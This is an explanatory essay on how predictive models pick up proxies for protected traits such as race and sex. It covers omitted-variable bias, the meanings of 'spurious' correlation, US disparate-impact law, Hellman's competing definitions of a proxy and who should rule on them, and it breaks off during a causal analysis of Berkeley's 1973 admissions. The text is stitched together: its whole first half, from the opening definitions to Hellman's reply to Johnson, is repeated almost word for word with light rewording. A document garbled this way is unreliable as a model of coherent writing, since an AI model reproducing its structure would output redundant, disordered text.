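# Who should decide whether a pattern learned by a model is a legitimate reason or a proxy

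## What makes a learned correlation a reason or a proxy

A predictive model is a program that estimates something unknown about a person from things already known. A bank may use one to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, an insurer to estimate future claims, and an employer to estimate how long a new hire will stay. Developers build a model by giving records of past cases to a learning algorithm, which finds the patterns that best predict the outcome, called the target. Each piece of information about a person that the model uses is a feature. Developers enter some features as columns of data, while others form inside the model during training as combinations that nobody chose or named.

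Many countries restrict by law the use of certain traits, such as race and sex, in decisions about people. These traits are called protected attributes. Many ordinary features correlate with them, so a model without data on race or sex can still treat people much as if it had that data. A feature that stands in for a protected attribute in this way is a proxy, while a legitimate reason is a feature that someone with the power to decide accepts as a fair ground for treating people differently. The same feature can look like either. For example, a postal code can indicate house prices and local jobs, but in a segregated city it can also indicate race.

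Data alone do not show whether a learned correlation is a reason or a proxy, so someone has to decide. A judge may do so when hearing a discrimination claim, a regulator when approving an insurer's prices, a panel of doctors when revising a clinical formula, or an engineer when deleting a column from a dataset without telling anyone. Some of them have formal authority to decide, while others do so only in practice. They know different things and their decisions bind different people, and it is an open question which of them should make the final decision.

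### How a model rebuilds a trait missing from its data

A model can use a proxy for a protected attribute even when the attribute is left out of its data. In 2012 Xerox, which wanted to keep its staff longer, hired a firm called Evolv, whose machine-learning system recommended job applicants. According to *Stretching Human Laws* (2022), the system received no data on race, but one of its best predictors of how long a person would stay was the distance from home to the office. In much of the United States, a person's address gives a good deal of information about their race. Prince (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a similar example for sex in car insurance, where shopping at a men's clothing store can predict accident claims because most of the shoppers are men.

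A linear model shows the mechanism in two lines. The legal philosopher Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, uses three letters that help here: T for the target, S for the protected (or "suspect") attribute and P for the feature that may be a proxy. Suppose that across the population

T = βS + γP + noise.

Here β is what S adds to the prediction for people with the same P, and γ is what P adds for people with the same S. If a developer now deletes S and fits the model again, the weight on P changes from γ to

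γ + βδ,

where δ is the share of people with trait S among those who have P, minus the share among those who do not. Statisticians call the extra term omitted-variable bias. P keeps its own predictive work and takes over whatever part of S's work it can carry. Nobody has to intend this. Training favours any weight that lowers the error, and this one does.

Real models have hundreds or thousands of features, and the lost information can spread thinly across all of them, so deleting the suspicious ones has a limited effect. The law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that when the intuitive proxies are removed, a model comes to rely on less intuitive ones. Online purchases or location data may reveal more about race than a postal code does. Almost every input correlates with race to some degree, so a developer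 who removed every correlated input would have little left to predict with.

The formula also shows when the problem is mild. If β is zero, there is no effect for P to pick up. Prince and Schwarcz similarly argue that the risk is greatest where a protected attribute carries predictive information that no permitted data capture more directly, as a gene for cancer does. Where race predicts default only because it tracks income, and the bank has good data on income, reconstructing race from other data improves predictions less. More data can therefore reduce a model's reliance on proxies, though it can also make the model better at finding them.

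### Two complaints inside the word "spurious"

Machine-learning researchers call a pattern "spurious" when a model ought not to use it. The word has a settled meaning in statistics, where it describes a correlation between two things that arises by chance or because some third thing drives both, although neither causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024) read 287 papers for *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* to find out what machine-learning researchers meant by the word. Only 12 papers (4%) relied on causation. In 44% a correlation counted as spurious because it would fail on new data, in 36% because it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% because it did harm, and in 18% because a human would not use it. Some papers gave more than one of these grounds.

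The word thus covers two complaints that call for different remedies. One is that the pattern will not hold outside the training data. The other is that the pattern holds and the decider still may not use it. Four of Bell and Wang's examples fill the possible combinations:

| | No fairness objection | Contested as unfair |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds on new data** | Brightness at night helps to predict the tide, because the phase of the moon drives both | An image generator draws nurses as women and chief executives as men, as most of them are |
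| **Fails on new data** | A pneumonia detector relies on a metal token that technicians place beside the patient in an X-ray | Amazon's hiring tool marked down women's résumés after training on résumés that came mostly from men |

Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different places, so its position indicated which hospital a scan came from, and therefore how common pneumonia was there. Scans from a hospital that places the token differently would reveal the fault. The Amazon tool fits its cell less clearly, because a pattern in past hiring can persist for years at a company that keeps hiring the same way.

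Testing can show whether a correlation holds on new data if someone first specifies which new data matter, a step that Bell and Wang found researchers often skip. Testing cannot show whether a model should be allowed to use the correlation. More data on nurses, for example, would only confirm that most are women. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of research on spurious correlations, formally defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the correct label. Under that definition, a proxy for race that predicts the label is not spurious.

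Whether a pattern is causal does not settle whether a model may use it either. Moonlight does not cause the tide, but people don't object to a forecaster using it. Racial discrimination lowers some people's income, and low income makes default more likely. That route from race to default is causal, yet people still object to it. Causal diagrams can show such routes, but someone must still decide which are fair. Most disputes about proxies concern the patterns that work, in the upper right cell of the table.

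### Why the label matters in law

American law separates two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment, which Europeans call direct discrimination, means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and it is hard to justify. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, means applying a neutral rule that burdens a protected group more and lacks sufficient justification. Neutral rules are much easier to defend. Someone who calls a postal code a proxy for race is arguing that a bank that uses it should have to justify it as if the bank had used race.

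Disparate impact entered American law through the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on intelligence tests for jobs at a generating plant. Black employees sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employment discrimination. The requirements disqualified far more Black than white applicants, and neither measured the ability to learn a particular job. A lower court ruled for the company because it saw no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. According to the reference publisher EBSCO's summary of the rule, an employer must prove that a requirement is relevant to the work if statistics show that it screens out one race.

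Later rulings, and an amendment that Congress passed in 1991, turned this into a test with three steps:

1. The plaintiff proves a disparity: the rule burdens a protected group more.
2. The employer proves business necessity: the rule serves a real need of the job.
3. The plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another rule that serves the same need with a smaller disparity, was available and that the employer refused it.

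Similar tests grew up for housing and credit, although federal agencies have been retreating from disparate impact since 2025.

The last two steps are harder to apply to learned models. An employer can easily show business necessity for a feature that predicts well, even if it predicts well because it tracks race. For this reason, Prince and Schwarcz list traditional disparate-impact liability among the remedies that do not work against proxies. In the final step, a rejected applicant must find a better model than the employer's, which the applicant has probably never been able to examine. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) would still leave that burden on plaintiffs if they can get the data for testing, arguing that they are best placed to keep defendants honest.

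### Three definitions of a proxy

A court or developer that wants to treat proxies strictly needs to know which features are proxies. Hellman sorts the existing answers into three groups and tests them on two hypothetical cases.

In the case Hellman calls Facebook Group, she supposes that the law forbids life insurers to use genetic information. An insurer's model has no genetic data, but it uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. Prince and Schwarcz note that the actual federal statute on genetic discrimination covers health insurers and employers, while the states differ on life insurance. In the other case, Unintentional Redlining, a bank's model has no data on race but uses postal codes to predict repayment, and Black and Latino borrowers disproportionately lose access to loans. The name refers to redlining, in which banks and insurers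 once refused to serve Black neighbourhoods.

The statistical definition comes from Prince and Schwarcz. A neutral practice is proxy discrimination if it burdens a protected group more and owes its usefulness, at least in part, to that very fact. To check, an analyst controls for the protected attribute and sees whether the feature still predicts. Some invented figures for 10,000 insurance applicants show how this works:

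| Applicants who make a claim | Group members | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | 585 of 9,000 (6.5%) |
| Carriers of the gene | 160 of 800 (20%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |
| Non-carriers | 10 of 200 (5%) | 405 of 8,100 (5%) |

In the top row, membership looks like a strong predictor because it is a proxy for the gene. The gap is 10.5 percentage points, but membership makes no difference among carriers or among non-carriers. In the formula, γ is zero and βδ accounts for the whole gap. The gene raises the claim rate by 15 points and the share of carriers is 70 points higher in the group, which gives 15 × 0.7 = 10.5 points.

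A proxy for one trait need not be a proxy for others. In Prince and Schwarcz's example, an insurer's model uses membership in a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Black applicants would probably pay more under this model. But membership would predict claims just as well after the analyst controlled for race, so on this definition the insurer discriminates by proxy on the basis of genes and only has a disparate impact on Black applicants.

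The postal code is a harder case, because whether it counts as a proxy depends on how the definition is worded. Hellman reads Prince and Schwarcz as requiring that the feature predict *only* because of its link to the protected attribute. A postal code also tracks wealth and income, so it would still predict repayment among borrowers of the same race and would not be a proxy on this reading. The phrase "at least in part" is broader. Suppose that 80% of borrowers in one postal code are Black and 20% in another, and the rest are white. Black borrowers default at rates of 12% in the first and 8% in the second, and white borrowers at 10% and 6%. The overall default rates are then 11.6% and 6.4%, a gap of 5.2 points, which falls to 4 points when race is held fixed. Under the strict reading the postal code is not a proxy, because most of the gap remains. Under the broad reading it is a proxy, because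 the other 1.2 points come from the difference in racial makeup, and many other features in a segregated country would be proxies too.

Under the explanatory definition, whether a feature is a proxy depends on history. In earlier work Hellman proposed, and then criticised, the view that P is a proxy for S when the two correlate and past discrimination or injustice explains why. Hellman reports a related view held by the philosopher Gabrielle Johnson, that a feature is a proxy when it picks out the people it does because of a causal chain that began with discrimination against the protected group, whether or not the feature still correlates with the protected attribute. On either view the postal code is plausibly a proxy for race, given how American neighbourhoods came to be segregated. Membership of the support group is probably not a proxy, since people with a genetic disease would seek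 each other's company even in a society that had never mistreated them.

The intentional definition comes from a constitutional case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts et al. v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts considered all qualified veterans for civil-service jobs before any non-veteran. At the time, 97.7% of American veterans were men. Helen Feeney, a non-veteran, had passed several examinations during 12 years as a state employee and each time ranked below men with lower scores. She sued under the equal protection clause of the Constitution because Title VII, the statute behind Griggs, exempts veterans' preferences, as *Intent & Equal Protection* (1983) explains. She lost by seven votes to two. The Court accepted that legislators could foresee the harm to women, but held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a course at least partly "because of" such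 harm, "not merely 'in spite of'" it.

Under that definition, neither of Hellman's cases involves a proxy, because no one at the insurer or the bank chose the feature to pick out people with the gene or people of a given race. The definition would also mean that machine learning produces almost no proxies.

| Definition | Facebook group, for the gene | Postal code, for race |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical, predicts *only* through the attribute | Proxy | Not a proxy |
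| Statistical, *at least in part* | Proxy | Proxy, if holding race fixed narrows the gap |
| Explanatory | Probably not | Plausibly a proxy |
| Intentional | Not a proxy | Not a proxy |

*Intent & Equal Protection* argued in 1983 that Feeney had made the intent standard virtually useless as a test of race and sex discrimination. The standard still applies to some decision-makers, though not always the ones critics of algorithms have in mind. For example, a university that favours applicants whose parents did not go to college, hoping to admit more Black and Latino students, chooses that criterion because of its link with race. Hellman notes that courts have not settled whether such an intention is enough to create a proxy. But a US Justice Department memorandum of July 2025 told recipients of federal funds that neutral criteria break the law if they serve as proxies and the recipient means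 to advantage or disadvantage people by a protected characteristic. That approach puts the university at legal risk, but not the bank.

In European law, the argument depends on where direct discrimination ends. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, proposed two tests for finding direct discrimination in algorithms, one for "proxy capacity" and one for "proxy use".

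### Why the examples cannot choose the definition

Hellman's main argument is that choosing the definition of "proxy" that gets the most cases right requires a moral judgement, which the word "right" conceals. Each definition is sound as a description of how people use the word. But people who ask whether a postal code is a proxy for race want to know whether a court or a bank should treat it as if it were race, and describing how postal codes and race are linked cannot answer that.

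Johnson disagrees and argues that the explanatory account correctly describes what a proxy is. Hellman replies that Johnson's method undermines this claim, because it treats the feeling that a case is "morally dubious" as evidence that the feature is connected to the protected group. A theory built on those feelings may describe what ought to count as a proxy rather than what is one. The reply seems to me strong against the method, though someone might still defend the same account in another way.

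## What makes a learned correlation a reason or a proxy

A predictive model is a program that estimates something unknown about a person from things already known. A bank may use one to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, an insurer to estimate future claims, and an employer to estimate how long a new hire will stay. Developers build a model by giving a learning algorithm records of past cases, and the algorithm finds the patterns that best predict the outcome, called the target. A feature is a piece of information about a person that the model uses. Developers enter some features as columns of data, while others are combinations that form inside the model during training and that nobody chose or named.

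The law in many countries restricts the use of certain traits, such as race and sex, known as protected attributes, in decisions about people. Many ordinary features correlate with these traits, so a model can treat people much as it would have if its data had included race or sex. A feature that stands in for a protected attribute in this way is a proxy. A feature is a legitimate reason if someone with the power to rule on it accepts it as fair ground for treating people differently. The same feature can look like either. A postal code, for example, correlates with house prices and local jobs and, in a segregated city, with race.

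Data alone do not show whether a learned correlation is a reason or a proxy, so someone has to decide. The decision may fall to a judge hearing a discrimination claim, a regulator approving an insurer's prices, a panel of doctors revising a clinical formula, or an engineer who deletes a column from a dataset without telling anyone. Some have formal authority to decide, while others do so only in practice. They know different things and their decisions bind different people, and it is an open question which of them should have the final say.

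### How a model rebuilds a trait missing from its data

A model can use a proxy for a protected attribute even when the attribute is left out of its data. *Stretching Human Laws* (2022) describes how Xerox, which wanted to keep its staff longer, hired a firm called Evolv in 2012 to recommend job applicants using machine learning. The system received no data on race, but one of its best predictors of how long a person would stay was the distance from home to the office. In much of the United States, an address reveals a good deal about race. *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince, 2020) gives a similar example from car insurance, where shopping at a men's clothing store can predict accident claims because it correlates with gender.

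A linear model shows the mechanism in two lines. The legal philosopher Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, uses three letters that help here: T for the target, S for the protected (or "suspect") attribute and P for the feature that may be a proxy. Suppose that across the population

T = βS + γP + noise.

Here β is what S adds to the prediction for people with the same P, and γ is what P adds for people with the same S. If a developer now deletes S and fits the model again, the weight on P changes from γ to

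γ + βδ,

where δ is the share of people with trait S among those who have P, minus the share among those who do not. Statisticians call the extra term omitted-variable bias. P keeps its own predictive work and takes over whatever part of S's work it can carry. Nobody has to intend this. Training favours any weight that lowers the error, and this one does.

Real models can have thousands of features, and the lost information can be spread thinly across all of them, so deleting the suspicious ones has limited effect. The law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that a model without the intuitive proxies comes to rely on less intuitive ones. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, points out that online purchases or location data may correlate with race more closely than a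 postal code does. Nearly every input correlates with race in some way, so removing every correlated input would leave a developer with little to predict from.

The formula also shows when the problem is mild. If β is zero, P has no effect to take over. Prince and Schwarcz similarly argue that the risk is greatest where a protected attribute carries predictive information that no permitted data capture more directly, as a gene linked to cancer does. If race predicts default only because it tracks income, and the bank has good data on income, reconstructing race improves the model's predictions less. More data can therefore reduce a model's dependence on proxies, although it can also make the model better at finding them.

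### Two complaints inside the word "spurious"

Machine-learning researchers use the word "spurious" for patterns that a model ought not to use. In statistics the word has a settled meaning: two things correlate by chance or because a third drives both, although neither causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers to find out what machine-learning researchers meant by it. Only 12 (4%) relied on causation. In 44% a correlation counted as spurious because it would fail on new data, in 36% because it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% because it did harm, and in 18% because a human would not use it. Some papers used more than one reason.

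The word thus covers two complaints that call for different remedies. One is that the pattern will not hold outside the training data. The other is that the pattern holds and the decider still may not use it. Four of Bell and Wang's examples fill the possible combinations:

| | No fairness objection | Contested as unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Holds on new data | Brightness at night helps to predict the tide, because the phase of the moon drives both | An image generator draws nurses as women and chief executives as men, as most of them are |
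| Fails on new data | A pneumonia detector relies on a metal token that technicians place beside the patient in an X-ray | Amazon's hiring tool marked down women's résumés after training on résumés that came mostly from men |

Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different places, so its position indicated the hospital and therefore how common pneumonia was there. Scans from a hospital that places the token differently would expose the fault. The Amazon tool fits its cell less clearly, because a pattern in past hiring can persist for years if the company keeps hiring the same way.

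Testing can settle the complaint about new data if someone first specifies which new data matter, a step that Bell and Wang found researchers often skip. It cannot settle the complaint about permission, because more data on nurses would only confirm that most are women. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of research on spurious correlations, formally defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the correct label, so a proxy for race that does predict the label is not spurious under that definition.

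Whether a pattern is causal doesn't settle whether a model may use it either. Moonlight does not cause the tide, but nobody minds if a forecaster uses it to predict the tide. Racial discrimination lowers some people's income, and low income makes default more likely. That route from race to default is causal, but people still object to using it. Causal diagrams can show such routes, but someone must still decide which of them are fair. Most disputes about proxies belong in the upper right cell of the table, among patterns that work.

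### Why the label matters in law

American law separates two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment, which Europeans call direct discrimination, means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and the decision-maker bears a heavy burden to justify it. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group more than others and lacks sufficient justification. Neutral rules are much easier to defend. Someone who calls a postal code a proxy for race is arguing that a bank should have to justify using it as if it had used race.

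Disparate impact entered American law through the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on intelligence tests for jobs at a generating plant. Black employees sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination. The requirements screened out a much larger share of Black than of white applicants, and neither measured the ability to learn a particular job. A lower court had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 for the employees. The reference publisher EBSCO summarises the rule as requiring an employer to prove that a requirement is relevant to the work if statistics show that it screens out one race.

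Later rulings, and an amendment that Congress passed in 1991, turned this into a test with three steps:

1. The plaintiff proves a disparity: the rule burdens a protected group more.
2. The employer proves business necessity: the rule serves a real need of the job.
3. The plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another rule that serves the same need with a smaller disparity, was available and that the employer refused it.

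Similar tests grew up for housing and credit, although federal agencies have been retreating from disparate impact since 2025.

The disparate-impact test works less well for learned models. An employer can easily show business necessity for a feature that predicts well, even if it predicts well because it tracks race. For this reason, Prince and Schwarcz list traditional disparate-impact liability among the remedies that do not work against proxies. To show that an alternative exists, a rejected applicant must find a better model than the employer's, which the applicant has probably never been able to examine. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, would still leave that burden on plaintiffs if they can get the data for testing, on the grounds that they are best placed to keep defendants honest.

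### Three definitions of a proxy

A court or developer that wants to treat proxies strictly needs to know which features are proxies. Hellman sorts the existing answers into three families and tests them on two hypothetical cases.

In the case Hellman calls Facebook Group, the law forbids life insurers to use genetic information. An insurer's model has no genetic data but uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. The prohibition is best taken as part of the hypothesis, since Prince and Schwarcz note that the federal statute on genetic discrimination covers health insurers and employers, while the states differ on life insurance. In the other case, Unintentional Redlining, a bank's model has no data on race but uses postal codes to predict repayment, and Black and Latino borrowers disproportionately lose access to loans. The name refers to the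 banks and insurers that once refused to serve Black neighbourhoods.

The statistical definition comes from Prince and Schwarcz. A neutral practice is proxy discrimination if it burdens a protected group more and owes its usefulness, at least in part, to that very fact. To check, an analyst controls for the protected attribute and sees whether the feature still predicts. Some invented figures for 10,000 insurance applicants show how this works:

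| Applicants who make a claim | Group members | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | 585 of 9,000 (6.5%) |
| Carriers of the gene | 160 of 800 (20%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |
| Non-carriers | 10 of 200 (5%) | 405 of 8,100 (5%) |

Membership is a proxy for the gene. It looks like a strong predictor in the top row, with a gap of 10.5 percentage points, but it makes no difference among carriers or among non-carriers. In the formula, γ is zero and βδ accounts for the whole gap. The gene raises the claim rate by 15 points and the share of carriers is 70 points higher in the group, which gives 15 × 0.7 = 10.5 points.

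A proxy for one trait need not be a proxy for another trait it correlates with. In Prince and Schwarcz's own version of the example, the Facebook group campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Black applicants would probably pay more under a model that used membership in the group. But membership would predict claims just as well after controlling for race, so on this definition the insurer discriminates by proxy on genes and only has a disparate impact on race.

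The postal code is a harder case, because the answer depends on how "proxy" is worded. Hellman reads Prince and Schwarcz as requiring that the feature predict *only* because of its link to the protected attribute. A postal code is not a proxy on that reading, since it also tracks wealth and income and would still predict repayment among borrowers of the same race. The phrase "at least in part" is broader. Suppose that borrowers are 80% Black and 20% white in one postal code, and 20% Black and 80% white in another. Black borrowers default at rates of 12% in the first and 8% in the second, and white borrowers at 10% and 6%. The overall default rates are 11.6% and 6.4%, a gap of 5.2 points, which falls to 4 points when race is held fixed. The postal code is not a proxy under the strict reading, because most of the gap remains, but it is one under the broad reading, because 1.2 points disappear.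 The broad reading would also make proxies of many other features in a segregated country.

In earlier work Hellman proposed, and then criticised, the explanatory definition, under which P is a proxy for S when past discrimination or injustice explains why the two correlate. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson holds a related view, as Hellman reports it: a feature is a proxy when discrimination against the protected group began the causal chain that led the feature to pick out the people it does. Johnson does not require that the feature still correlate with the protected attribute. On either view, the postal code is plausibly a proxy for race, because past discrimination helped segregate American neighbourhoods. Membership of the support group is probably not a proxy, since people with a genetic disease would seek each other's company even in a society that had never mistreated them.

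The intentional definition comes from constitutional law, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts considered every veteran who qualified for a civil-service job ahead of every non-veteran. Helen Feeney, a non-veteran, had passed several examinations during 12 years as a state employee and each time ranked below male veterans with lower scores. At the time, 97.7% of American veterans were men. *Intent & Equal Protection* (1983) explains that Feeney sued under the Constitution's equal protection clause because Title VII, the statute behind *Griggs*, exempts veterans' preferences. She lost by seven votes to two. The Court accepted that legislators could foresee the harm to women, but held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a course at least partly "because of" such harm and not merely "in spite of" it.

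Under that definition, neither of Hellman's cases contains a proxy, because no one at the insurer or the bank chose the feature to single out people with the gene or people of a given race. By the same definition, machine learning would produce almost no proxies.

| Definition | Facebook group, for the gene | Postal code, for race |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical, predicts *only* through the attribute | Proxy | Not a proxy |
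| Statistical, *at least in part* | Proxy | Proxy, if holding race fixed narrows the gap |
| Explanatory | Probably not | Plausibly a proxy |
| Intentional | Not a proxy | Not a proxy |

*Intent & Equal Protection* argued in 1983 that Feeney had made the intent standard virtually useless as a test of race and sex discrimination. The standard may still apply to some people, though hardly the ones critics of algorithms have in mind. For example, a university that favours applicants whose parents did not go to college, hoping to admit more Black and Latino students, chooses that criterion because of its link with race. Hellman notes that existing law leaves it unclear whether such an intention is enough to create a proxy. But in July 2025 the US Justice Department told recipients of federal funds that neutral criteria are unlawful if they function as proxies and the recipient means to advantage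 or disadvantage people by a protected characteristic. Under that approach, the university would risk breaking the law, but the bank would not.

In European law, the argument is about how far direct discrimination extends. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) proposed two tests for finding it in algorithms, "proxy capacity" and "proxy use".

### Why the examples cannot choose the definition

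Hellman's main argument is that choosing the definition that gets the most cases right involves a hidden moral judgement about what counts as right. Each definition is plausible as a description of how people use the word "proxy". But people who ask whether a postal code is a proxy for race want to know whether a court or a bank should treat it as if it were race, and they can't settle that by describing how the two are linked.

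Johnson disagrees and defends the explanatory account as the correct description of what a proxy is. Hellman replies that Johnson's method undermines this claim, because it treats the feeling that a case is "morally dubious" as evidence that the feature has a real connection to the protected group. A theory built on those feelings may describe what ought to count as a proxy rather than what a proxy is. This is a good objection to Johnson's method, but someone might still be able to defend the same account in another way.

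If the question is a moral one, Hellman continues, the answer depends on two further disputes. One is whether discrimination depends on the reasons a person takes himself to be acting on or on what caused the decision. For example, Jack sincerely rejects race as a consideration but unconsciously rates a Black candidate lower and hires a white one. He has discriminated by race on the view based on causes, but not on the view based on reasons. The view based on reasons allows only the intentional definition, and a model, which has no reasons of its own, almost never discriminates by proxy. The view based on causes allows all three definitions.

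The remaining dispute is why the law protects some traits at all. Hellman answers that treating people differently by race or sex is especially likely to demean them, so a feature should count as a proxy when using it sends a similarly demeaning message. Marking down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, sends such a message. Excluding a postal code plausibly does too, because people know the history of redlining, but Hellman thinks it a closer case. A preference for first-generation students does not, even when a university adopts it to increase racial diversity. In *Learning to Discriminate*, Davies and Douglas similarly conclude that, on some explanations of why discrimination is wrong, a criminal sentencing tool that is a perfect proxy for race is plausibly as bad as open racial profiling.

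Hellman's test has a drawback when applied to machine learning. A weighted combination of several hundred purchase records has no public meaning, so it is hard to see how using it could demean anyone, but it may track race more closely than any postal code. Someone who thinks the law protects race to prevent unequal outcomes would call the combination a proxy.

### Judges, developers and other adjudicators

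Courts have not defined a proxy in a way that others could apply. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* contrasts two judicial statements. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let only descendants of people who lived in Hawaii in 1778 vote for the trustees of a state agency. The majority held that ancestry was a proxy for race, even though some white people qualified to vote and some Polynesians did not. In 2023, Justice Clarence Thomas described laws that had helped freed slaves after the Civil War as race-neutral because not all Black Americans had been slaves. Both classifications matched race imperfectly, but only the one in Hawaii was treated as a proxy for it.

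The article's larger claim is that developers have taken over the decision about what counts as a proxy. A developer who deletes postal codes in the name of equality but keeps other features that correlate just as strongly with race has decided what counts as racial, often without having to defend the choice. Technical fixes do not remove that choice. Some economists would remove the correlation with race from every feature, which means taking a recorded race variable at face value. Others would ignore the inputs and compare the model's outcomes by race, and must then decide how large a disparity is acceptable.

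The article overstates its case when it calls this a role "once exclusively reserved for judges". Prince and Schwarcz record that insurance textbooks of the 1950s stressed to underwriters the importance of determining an applicant's race, and underwriters did this without a judge overseeing them. The scale is new, as is the prospect of ruling on combinations of data that nobody can put into words. The article is right that something is lost, however, because deleting a column of data is neither public nor open to appeal, while a court's judgment is public and usually open to appeal, even when its reasoning is thin.

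Some people propose other decision-makers. Fagan suggests that lawmakers could cap the power of proxies and adjust the caps as courts and developers learn more. One of Prince and Schwarcz's options would reverse the default by letting companies use only features that a statute or regulator had approved. Medical experts can decide what belongs in a clinical formula. Auditors can independently check what developers say about a system. The people a model scores may know what a feature means in their lives when nobody else does.

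We can compare these adjudicators by what each knew about the feature, the model and the people affected. We can also compare what test each applied, whether it resembled any of the three definitions, whom the ruling bound and who could appeal against it. The answers seldom all favour one adjudicator. A developer knows the model and can change it the same afternoon, but the people it scores may never learn that anyone made a ruling. A court can hear both sides and bind the company, but it may first learn of the feature years later, from an expert's report.

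## Graduate admissions at Berkeley and the limits of causal analysis

For autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of male graduate applicants and 35% of female applicants. Whether this gap was discrimination depends largely on the department to which each person applied. People made these decisions without a predictive model, but researchers in machine learning fairness have since used the case to explain causal methods. These methods trace the routes by which a protected attribute such as sex can affect a decision, so that someone can judge each route separately.

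### Where the gap went

In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) studied 12,763 applications, 8,442 from men and 4,321 from women. If Berkeley had admitted men and women at the same overall rate, it would have admitted 277 more women, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Each department's faculty largely decided whom to admit, so the authors looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 departments they could test, four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26, and six had admitted significantly fewer men, with a combined shortfall of 64.

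The shortfall of 277 disappeared because women tended to apply to departments that were hard for anyone to enter. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English but only 2% of the applicants to mechanical engineering. When Bickel and colleagues calculated the expected number of women admitted to each department and added the results, the total was 1,433, compared with the 1,493 women actually admitted. Chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about 3 times in 1,000.

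A statistics textbook, Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, gives the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
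| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments but at a lower rate overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 7% of the women did. Freedman and colleagues calculate that if men and women had applied to the departments in the same proportions, 39% of the men and 43% of the women would have been admitted.

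Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees had been fair on the whole. They defined discrimination as a decision influenced by an applicant's sex when sex is immaterial to the qualifications for entry, which concerns only what the committees did. But Bickel and colleagues did not treat the women's choices as free. Women had less preparation in mathematics, and the departments that required more of it were, on average, easier to enter. They wrote that socialisation and education "shunted" women towards crowded and poorly funded fields.

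Department choice can therefore look like either a legitimate reason or a proxy. An English department has a limited number of places and can only choose among its own applicants, which supports treating the choice as a reason. But applicants' choices partly reflect unequal schooling, and the university helps decide how many places each field has. Someone can therefore object to the overall gap between men and women without accusing any committee of favouring men.

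### Splitting the gap between two routes

A causal diagram represents each variable as a point and each possible influence as an arrow. The Berkeley diagram has arrows from sex to department choice, from department choice to admission, and directly from sex to admission. Department choice is a mediator, a variable through which a protected attribute affects an outcome. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules the influence out, while a drawn arrow allows for an influence that may turn out to be zero.

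Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, turn this diagram into a simplified model with only two departments, arts and sciences. Let S be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, D be 1 for an application to the sciences, and Y be 1 for admission. Then

P(D = 1) = 0.5 + λS

P(Y = 1) = 0.1 + αS + βD.

Here λ is the extra share of men who apply to the sciences, β is the advantage of applying there, and α is whatever the committees add for being a man. A man's chance of admission is 0.1 + α + β(0.5 + λ) and a woman's is 0.1 + 0.5β, so the gap between them is

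α + λβ.

The gap in the six departments is about 14 percentage points. The model produces this gap if λ is 0.2, β is 0.7 and α is zero, in which case the committees ignore sex. It produces the same gap if α is 0.14 and β is zero, in which case they openly favour men. Nobody can tell from the overall admission rates which version is true. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs' experts present the false one to the court.

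With figures for each department, an analyst can estimate the size of each route. Write Y(m, D(w)) for the result if committees treated an applicant as a man but the applicant chose a department as a woman would. The two path-specific effects are then

direct effect = P[Y(m, D(w))] − P[Y(w, D(w))]

indirect effect = P[Y(m, D(m))] − P[Y(m, D(w))],

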